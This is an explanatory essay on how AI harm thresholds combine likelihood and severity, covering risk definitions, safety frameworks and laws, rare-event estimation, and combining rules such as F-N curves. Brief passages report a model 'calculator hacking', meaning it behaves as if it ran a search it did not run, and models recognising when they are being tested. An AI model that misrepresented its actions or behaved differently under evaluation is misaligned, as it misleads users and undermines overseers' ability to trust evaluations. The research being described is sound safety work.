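# Likelihood and Severity in AI Harm Thresholds

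## Harm thresholds, likelihood and severity

A harm threshold is a predefined line that, when crossed, triggers a safety action such as blocking an output, adding safeguards, delaying a release or halting development. The line can be based on how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the content filters on its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". Google notes that the first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. If so, a filter that blocks only the sentence more likely to be unsafe lets the more severe one through, and vice versa.

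Developers and lawmakers have set harm thresholds at several points in the life of an AI system. Some apply to single outputs, as when a filter scores a piece of text and blocks it if the score passes a set level. Others apply to a whole model before its release. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

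The term "Critical" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company safety framework in which the developer commits in advance to what it will do when a model reaches a given level. The framework has two levels, High, which requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical, which also requires them during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by mid-August 2026.

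Governments have also asked for thresholds. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), companies agreed to set out the points at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. California then made a version of this compulsory with SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but lets developers set the capability thresholds.

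### Risk

People who set harm thresholds usually describe them as limits on risk, which has a settled two-part definition in safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51 and meant for committees that write safety standards, defines risk as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and its severity. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of electrical engineering, uses the same wording, taken from the guide's 1999 edition. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Guide 51 as the root of many international product standards.

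EU law has adopted this formula. The 2023 regulation on general product safety defines risk in nearly the same way, as shown on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* page. The 2024 EU AI Act defines it as the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Neither Guide 51 nor the Act contains a rule for combining probability and severity.

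Guide 51 also distinguishes risk from hazard, which is a potential source of harm. The probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. A company can therefore raise the risk by opening an unchanged model to ten times as many people, even though the hazard stays the same. The guide's own threshold is "tolerable risk", the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Engineering can inform where that threshold is set, but the decision is a social judgement.

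Usage is looser outside these texts. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell notes that risk can mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time, with no reference to consequences. ISO's general vocabulary for risk management, which InterPARES Trust reproduces in its terminology database, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be positive. Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026). Definitions can vary even within one company. OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

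Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the two-part idea a more exact form. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each scenario on the analyst's list yields a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

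R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For a chatbot, one triplet might consist of a scenario (a user follows wrong dosing advice), its probability over a year of use, and the resulting injury. Kaplan and Garrick define the hazard as the same list without the probabilities, {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. They use the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone in a rowboat and to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*, although the person in the rowboat faces a large risk and the passenger a small one.

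In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". For a single scenario, multiplication makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance whenever the products match, and they thought the two were clearly different. To answer the complaint that no list of scenarios is ever complete, they added one more entry for everything the analysts had not thought of, and asked what probability to assign it.

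### What makes a harm severe

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Some authors call it magnitude, impact or consequence. It has several components, and a threshold can count only some of them.

Severity depends partly on how badly each person is harmed. The UK product-safety office, OPSS, describes four categories of injury from European product law, ranging from those that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death. Severity also depends on how many people are harmed, and thresholds for this differ widely. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, one person's death is enough for a "serious incident". California's definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds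 of billions of dollars. An accident that killed 60 people would meet the severity thresholds in both laws but fall well short of OpenAI's.

The California text also requires that the damage come from a single incident. Under that definition, a thousand separate incidents with one death each would not count as a catastrophe, even if one model had clearly contributed to all of them.

An analysis can keep the severity of harm to each person separate from the number of people harmed. Kaplan and Garrick reproduced a table from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel by rail, with the number of people exposed on one axis and the radiation dose on the other. Each cell gave the probability that at least that many people would receive at least that dose. The probability was about 1 in 85,000 for one person at the lowest dose listed, and about 4 in a billion for a thousand people at the highest.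 A single severity score for the shipment would not have shown whether the danger was a slight dose to many people or a large dose to a few.

Reversibility also matters. The injury categories that OPSS describes depend partly on whether the victim can recover. Under the AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that meet several conditions, one of which is that the resulting harm would be immediate or would have no feasible remedy. A very large harm may therefore fall outside the company's main thresholds if it is slow and people could repair it.

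Measuring severity requires a unit. Deaths are easy to count but leave out all other harms. Money can cover many kinds of loss, but the total depends on which costs are counted. Anterola and colleagues based their work on cyber risk on an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence and excludes stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. A threshold calibrated on one of these figures would not work with the other, even though both are in dollars.

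A definition that gives one threshold in casualties and another in dollars implies an exchange rate, even if nobody intended one. If 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion, California's rate is $20 million per person. OpenAI's definition uses thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies a rate of roughly $100 million per person. Neither text claims that its two thresholds are equivalent, and the rates probably differ only because each threshold was a round number.

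Likelihood and severity are hardest to assess for harm to rights. Guide 51 covers only harm to health, property and the environment, whereas the AI Act applies nearly the same formula to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and that its weight depends partly on how the affected person perceives it. In its impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts do put a monetary value on such effects when they award damages. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Such awards probably could not measure damage to democracy or the rule of law, which have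 no single claimant.

### Levels in order and amounts

When no unit of measurement fits a harm, assessors usually rate it by level. A scale of low, medium, high and very high is ordinal, meaning that it ranks harms without showing how far apart they are. A cardinal scale measures amounts, such as deaths or euros, so it can show that one harm is three times as bad as another. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposed risk assessment method, ranks affected groups by how severely they are harmed and needs only an ordinal scale. Gasiola and colleagues likewise argue that assessors can rank interferences with rights, as judges do when they decide that data protection outweighs the freedom to run a business in a particular case.

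Multiplying an ordinal likelihood level by an ordinal severity level gives a number with no fixed meaning, because it depends on labels that the assessor was free to choose. Suppose an assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4. Harm A has likelihood 4 and severity 2, for a score of 8. Harm B has likelihood 2 and severity 3, for a score of 6, so A ranks as worse. But the severity labels only indicate order, so the assessor could just as well have used 1, 2, 5 and 10. A would still score 8, but B would score 10 and rank as worse, even though neither the harms nor the order of the severity levels had changed.

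Amounts do not have this defect, provided that zero stands for no harm. Counting in hundreds of deaths instead of single deaths divides every product by 100, so the ranking stays the same. Levels can also support arithmetic if their author states the spacing. If each step on both scales means ten times more, the levels should be added. A harm at likelihood 1 and severity 5 then equals one at likelihood 3 and severity 3, although multiplication would give 5 and 9. For this reason, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that designers of safety tests clarify whether their severity levels stand for equal intervals, power-law steps or catastrophic thresholds. Writing scores as decimals does not supply that information. The severity score in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* runs from 0.0 to 1.0 but has no stated unit, and nothing in the documentation supports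 reading 0.8 as twice as harmful as 0.4.

### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the condition that sets off the safety action. It can depend on likelihood, severity or both. Google says its Gemini filter uses likelihood alone, blocking text based on its probability of being unsafe and "not on the severity of the harm". SB 53's reporting rule uses severity alone. Once a catastrophic risk has produced actual harm, the developer has 15 days from discovery to report it, regardless of how probable the event once seemed. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which Anterola and colleagues quote, combines the two by referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the sum over possible outcomes of probability times severity.

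The choice decides which harms anyone acts on. The table applies one trigger of each kind to three invented harms.

| Harm | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Likelihood trigger (1 in 100 or more) | Severity trigger (50 deaths or more) | Combined trigger (0.05 expected deaths or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Act | – | Act |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | – | Act | Act |
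| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | – | Act | – |

Each trigger selects a different set of harms. Someone who treated a likelihood trigger as a limit on risk would miss harm B, which has the most expected deaths of the three.

Real thresholds are often harder to classify than these. California's definition of catastrophic risk gives numbers for severity but only the words "foreseeable and material" for likelihood. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds, based on what a model can do or help someone do. They serve as proxies for risk, not estimates of it. OpenAI does put figures on severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, found that the company uses them to classify capabilities and states no tolerance for the risk itself. Classifying any filter, test, framework or law therefore requires checking which quantity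 triggers action and whether it is the one its makers name.

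## What a stated likelihood is the likelihood of

When a likelihood triggers action, it matters which event the likelihood refers to. AI safety documents use "likelihood" and "probability" for at least six quantities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same system.

### Six quantities with one name

A classifier's confidence is the estimated probability that a piece of text belongs to a harmful class. Google's Gemini filter blocks text based on such a score. The score applies to text that already exists, so it doesn't measure how often the model writes harmful text.

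The rate of bad outputs in a test is the share of test items on which the model misbehaved. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and took one answer to each with randomness switched off. Of those answers, 1.6 percent were harmful. A different set of requests would have given a different rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79 percent of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions like this one, and recommends calling them observed frequencies instead of probabilities.

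The rate in real use is the same kind of count, made on actual conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did "calculator hacking", or using a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate in ChatGPT traffic was 35.2 per 100,000.

A bad output does not always hurt anyone, so the chance that it leads to harm is separate from the chance that the model produces it. If a chatbot explains how to make a toxic gas, the harm depends on whether the reader tries to make it and succeeds. Halving a model's toxicity score therefore does not necessarily halve the harm, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out.

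The chance of at least one event in a year depends on exposure as well as on the model. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of reading "probability" in the EU AI Act as the chance that at least one interaction with an AI system causes harm during the year, rather than the chance that a given interaction does.

Finally, a probability can be the chance that a claim about the model is true. When OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, OpenAI was uncertain whether Astra had the ability, not how often Astra would use it.

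Multiplying two of these quantities together, and then by the number of uses, gives the expected number of harms:

expected harms = number of uses × rate of bad outputs in real use × chance that harm follows a bad output

If there are a billion conversations a day, one in 10 million produces a bad output, and 1 in 100 bad outputs causes harm, the expected number of harms is one a day. A classifier's confidence does not belong in this calculation. A rate measured in testing can be used in place of the real rate only if the test resembles real use.

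### Accumulation over many uses

Suppose that each of n uses has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harm is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the example above, p is one in a billion and n is a billion a day. The chance of a day without harm is then about 1/e, or 37 percent, and the chance of at least one harm is 63 percent. The table describes the same system in five ways, assuming that 500 million users have two conversations a day each.

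| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes harm | 1 in 1 billion |
| A given user's conversations cause harm within a year | About 1 in 1.4 million |
| At least one conversation causes harm on a given day | 63% |
| At least one conversation causes harm in a given week | 99.9% |
| At least one conversation causes harm in a given year | Almost 100% |

All five figures are correct. Under a threshold of "less than one in a million", the system would pass on the first two and fail on the other three. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40 percent of similar days. It may also mean a 40 percent chance at any given moment, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point during the day.

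The product np is the expected number of harms, and it is close to the chance of at least one only when np is small. If np is 0.01, or 1 percent, the formula gives 0.995 percent. Angell and colleagues treat the expected number and the chance as equal in a footnote about a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one is again 63 percent.

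Real queries differ in how likely they are to produce a bad output. For queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk and finds that it can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad output.

Harms may also come in batches, for instance when a faulty update affects every user at once. If a hundred harms occur on one day in a hundred and none on the others, the average is still one a day, but the chance of any harm on a given day is only 1 percent. The formula for independent uses would give a chance of 63 percent and would not show how bad the one day is.

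### What zero failures in a test prove

A test without failures has an observed failure rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance. For n independent trials, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would still pass all 3,000 trials about 5 percent of the time.

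Doctors have long used this rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it for operations with a reported complication rate of zero. They stated it for samples of more than 30 patients.

The bound is weak at the scale of a popular chatbot, where a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million failures in a billion conversations. To lower the bound to 1 in a billion, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure, which is three days of traffic in the example above. Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more data than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples.

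The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not a best estimate. To get a best estimate, a Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a statement of which rates were plausible before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting estimates. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1 in 3,000. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 6,000. The paper recommends basing the prior on what is known about the event, and cautions that a 95 percent bound chosen to be safe can backfire when analysts use it in later calculations.

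The bound also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators in a trial with "zero events" looked for side effects, how many patients they followed and for how long. If an automated grader catches only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The bound applies only to the population that the trials came from. Suppose that a model always fails on one topic, which makes up 1 percent of real conversations but is absent from the test. The model passes all 3,000 trials, yet its real failure rate is ten times the supposed upper bound.

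Failures do cluster this way. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school math problems. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, at low reasoning effort, and about 82 percent of its failures on one problem came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test without that fraction would have missed most of those failures.

The likelihood of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded and how many times it is made. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer with the original wording and a 19 percent chance with the most effective rephrasing. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful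 answer to 74 percent of the requests, up from 1.6 percent with a single answer.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts produced by GPT-5.2 to a detector based on the same model. The detector labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real traffic. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it always changes its behaviour. Running more trials of the same kind would not remove the possibility that the model behaves differently when tested.

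### Estimating behaviours too rare to see

Because plain sampling almost always returns zero for very rare behaviours, researchers have looked for indirect methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that a randomly generated input would make a very small model, with one to four layers, output a particular token (a word or part of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

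The most successful methods used importance sampling. The researcher samples from a distribution q in which the rare event is more common than in the original distribution p, then gives each sampled input x that causes the event the weight p(x)/q(x). An input 1,000 times as common under q as under p counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original probability, provided q covers every input that can cause the event. In practice, the estimate is still zero if none of the sampled inputs causes the event.

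Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead extrapolated from queries that had not yet caused a failure. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

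log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test. Setting S to 1/n then gives a forecast of the riskiest query among n.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, fitting it on 100 to 1,000 queries and checking it on 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger than tenfold.

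These results come from favourable conditions. The test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation was 1,000-fold, far short of the step from a laboratory test to billions of conversations. Most experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, although a model can give the same information in many ways.

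Angell and colleagues addressed this last limitation. They made a model less safe by changing its internal activations, sampled its answers, and had an automated judge mark the harmful ones. They then used importance sampling to estimate how likely the original model was to give harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

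*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that requires only a model's responses. The researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long answers to prompts that a fixed procedure builds from random numbers. The results can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but the researchers caution against reading them as rates in real use.

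Estimation methods also differ in the direction of their errors. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. The choice of estimator for a catastrophic harm therefore depends partly on which error is judged worse.

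The problem remains open. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviours, which can also help in estimating their probability. The researchers used a small model and a billion labelled responses, so they knew the right answers. No method was both efficient and faithful. Prompting the model to show the behaviour was efficient but gave unrepresentative examples, and training on real examples required finding enough of them first.

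OpenAI's approach addresses the mismatch between tests and real use more directly. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the measured rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

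The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the rate later observed. Under a threshold of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed on its forecast even though its actual rate was over the limit. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect better engineering to reduce. Rarity is harder to overcome, since they note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of such a failure appearing at least once in the simulation is 9.5 percent.

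### Randomness and ignorance

Some of these probabilities describe randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), and others describe ignorance about it (epistemic uncertainty). A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may answer the same request safely one time and harmfully the next, and further testing will not remove that variation. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a fixed fact that evaluators may not know, and better tests can settle it.

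The formula for accumulation gives the wrong answer if p includes uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a flaw that causes harm once per million conversations, and that without the flaw it causes none. The average probability of harm per conversation is 1 in 10 million. Over 100 million conversations, the formula then gives a 99.995 percent chance of at least one harm. The correct figure is 10 percent, because a model without the flaw causes no harm however many conversations it has. The expected number of harms is 10 either way, but it comes from a 10 percent chance of about 100 harms and a 90 percent chance of none.

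A single claim can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. Their audit of GPT-5.4 conversations found none. The 0.003 percent is a rate of behaviour, which is separate from how confident one should be in the hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, a new behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

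### Making a risk look small

These ambiguities let a company choose a favourable number. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and argue that the EU AI Act could allow it, because the Act leaves many risk assessments to the companies that provide or use the systems. They base this argument on incentives and do not document a case.

A company can choose which event its stated likelihood refers to. It can report the chance of harm per interaction, which is nearly always small, and leave out the number of interactions. This matters most for minor harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues use the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. The risk looks low when each post is assessed separately, but the total effect on the user may be serious.

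A company can also make a risk look small by collecting little data. If it takes the observed frequency as the probability, a harm it has never recorded gets a probability of zero, and so the risk is also zero. Thirty clean trials then give the same estimate as 3,000, and a company that tests less is less likely to find a problem. The 3/n bound instead gives companies a reason to test more, since it falls from about 10 percent after 30 clean trials to 0.1 percent after 3,000. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would also make it harder for a company to pick a convenient event.

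Drug regulation already works partly in this way. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance applies the 3/n rule to some side effects that did not appear in trials and were found only after the drug went on sale. The article notes that the rule can overstate how often these side effects occur.

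## Rules for combining likelihood and severity

People who agree on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be can still reach different decisions if they use different rules to combine the two. In a hypothetical example, three AI systems can each cause one kind of fatal accident. Each year, system A has a 50 percent chance of an accident that kills 4 people, system B has a 0.01 percent chance of one that kills 10,000, and system C has a 1 percent chance of one that kills 60. The expected deaths per year are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C.

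The table applies seven rules to these systems. P(E) is the probability of event E within a year, s(E) is its severity in deaths, and Σ is the sum over all possible events. Numbers in parentheses are scores.

| Rule | Act if | Cut-offs used here | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood cut-off | P(E) ≥ p | p = 10% | Act | – | – |
| Severity cut-off | s(E) ≥ S | S = 1,000 | – | Act | – |
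| Expected harm | Σ P(E)·s(E) ≥ T | T = 1 | Act (2) | Act (1) | – (0.6) |
| Severity-first screening | s(E) ≥ S, then Σ P(E)·s(E) ≥ T | S = 50, T = 1 | – | Act | – |
| Probability-first screening | P(E) ≥ p, then Σ P(E)·s(E) ≥ T | p = 0.1%, T = 1 | Act | – | – |
| Exceedance limit | P(harm ≥ S) > p | S = 50, p = 0.1% | – | – | Act |
| Extra weight on large accidents | Σ P(E)·s(E)² ≥ W | W = 100 | – (8) | Act (10,000) | – (36) |

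C has the fewest expected deaths, yet it is the only system that breaks the exceedance limit. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and some others would make the rules agree more often. With a cut-off of 0.5 expected deaths, for example, the expected-harm rule would select all three systems. The results also depend on the period, since C's likelihood would reach the 10 percent cut-off if it were measured over 11 years instead of one.

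### Expected harm and its blind spot

Expected harm depends on both likelihood and severity, unlike a cut-off on one quantity. Doubling either the probability or the severity of an accident doubles its expected harm. The total also stays the same however finely an analyst divides the scenarios, since one accident with a 1 percent chance adds as much as ten equally severe variants with a 0.1 percent chance each.

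However, Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplication applies here. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) illustrates it with a one-gram grain of sand that has a 10 percent chance of falling on your head and a one-kilogram stone that has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected weight is 0.1 grams in both cases.

Gasiola and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that an extreme harm with a low probability may count as "minimal risk" because the product of severity and probability is small. In general, a harm of severity s stays under a threshold T whenever its probability is below T/s. With a threshold of one expected death a year, a system that could kill 10 million people would pass if the chance of it doing so were below 1 in 10 million a year.

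The rule accounts for severity, since the permitted probability falls as severity rises. Critics of the rule have to argue either that extreme harms deserve more than proportional weight or that nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably.

### Screening in two stages

A severity-first rule assesses severity, then considers likelihood only if the harm would be severe enough. Gasiola and colleagues point out that probability is hard to estimate, so a regulator may want to spend money on estimating it only where the harm would be severe. A probability-first rule reverses the two steps. Gasiola and colleagues argue that "order matters", because the two rules would classify different systems as high-risk.

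With two fixed cut-offs, the order of the checks does not change the result. Suppose a regulator acts on any system that could kill at least 50 people and has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year. If the regulator checks severity first, B and C pass, and the likelihood check then removes B. If it checks likelihood first, A and C pass, and the severity check then removes A. Either way, the regulator acts only on C, because a system has to meet both conditions.

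Severity-first and probability-first screening can give different results when the second stage uses another test. In the table, that test is an expected harm of at least one death a year. Severity-first screening removes A and then selects B, whereas probability-first screening removes B and then selects A. The results differ because the two approaches set a cut-off for different quantities, not because of the order of the steps. A regulator who checked expected harm before severity would still select B.

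The order does matter when nobody assesses what fails the first screen. A severity-first regulator would never estimate A's likelihood, so it would not learn that A has the most expected deaths. A probability-first regulator would never estimate how many people B could kill. With two fixed cut-offs, both regulators would still act on the same systems, but they would know different things about the rest. If B later became ten times as likely to cause an accident, it would reach the likelihood cut-off of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who had already estimated B's severity would know at once that B now met both conditions.

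A limited budget can have a similar effect. A regulator with enough staff to investigate only one of the systems would choose B if it ranked them by severity and A if it ranked them by likelihood.

### Exceedance limits and F-N curves

An exceedance limit caps the probability that harm reaches or passes a given size in a given period:

P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p

Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use exceedance limits, which cap the total probability of harm at or above a given severity. For a system with only one possible accident, such a limit works like a pair of fixed cut-offs on severity and likelihood. The two differ when a system can fail in several ways. Suppose a system has 20 independent failure scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 50 or more people. Each scenario alone is below a likelihood cut-off of 1 in 1,000 per year. Together they have about a 1 in 500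 chance per year of killing that many people, which breaks an exceedance limit of 1 in 1,000.

A single limit treats all harms of at least size S the same. If S is 50 deaths, an accident that kills 60 people counts as much as one that kills 10,000, and an accident that kills 49 does not count. A therefore passes, even though it has the most expected deaths.

A regulator can cover smaller accidents by adding other criteria. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, describes a proposal to use three together: a limit on the risk to any individual, a limit on large accidents, and a comparison of costs and benefits. Whether A would break the individual limit depends on how many people are exposed. If its two expected deaths a year fall among 100 workers, each worker has a 2 percent annual chance of dying, compared with 1 in 5 million for each user if they fall among 10 million users.

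Another solution is to set a limit for every size of accident. An F-N curve shows the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people, usually with both axes on logarithmic scales. As London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* explains, such diagrams can show past accidents, the results of a risk analysis, or the criteria for what is tolerable. To set a criterion, a regulator draws a line and requires the whole curve to stay on or below it:

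F(N) ≤ k/N^α

On logarithmic scales, the line is straight with a slope of −α, and the constant k sets its height. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer if α = 1 and a hundred times rarer if α = 2. For a system with one possible accident of probability p, the criterion caps p·N^α, which is expected deaths when α = 1 and the weighted score in the last row of the table when α = 2.

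The results are harder to defend for systems with several possible accidents. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk*, object that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. On a line with k = 0.1 and α = 1, a system with a 0.11 percent annual chance of killing 100 people exceeds the 0.1 percent limit for that size, although it has only 0.11 expected deaths a year. A system whose curve ran exactly along the line from 1 death to 1,000 would pass with 0.75 expected deaths a year.

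The line can give inconsistent results, as a hypothetical choice between two systems shows. System X has a 1.5 percent chance of killing 10 people, and system Y has a 0.015 percent chance of killing 1,000. The line's limits for those death tolls are 1 percent and 0.01 percent, so both systems exceed them. If a company plans to toss a coin to decide which one to build, the chance of 10 or more deaths before the toss is about 0.76 percent, and the chance of 1,000 deaths is 0.0075 percent. The plan is within the limit for every death toll, so a regulator who followed the line would reject both systems but accept a coin toss between them.

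Evans and Verlander prefer a rule that minimises expected disutility, or average harm. If u(N) is how bad it is for N people to die in one accident, the rule minimises Σ P(E)·u(N). Setting u(N) = N gives expected deaths, while u(N) = N² gives large accidents extra weight. Under either version, the coin toss scores halfway between X and Y, so it can never be better than both.

### Extra weight on large accidents

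One argument for giving extra weight to accidents with many deaths is that the public reacts more strongly to deaths that happen together. London Reconnections notes that such an accident usually gets more media attention than the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

In 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a rule for deciding where to put nuclear power plants that gave extra weight to large radioactive releases. The usual criteria were general, such as a minimum distance from any town. As Momal recounts, Farmer drew a diagram with the size of a release on one axis and the number of years between such releases on the other. A line joined the combinations he considered equally risky.

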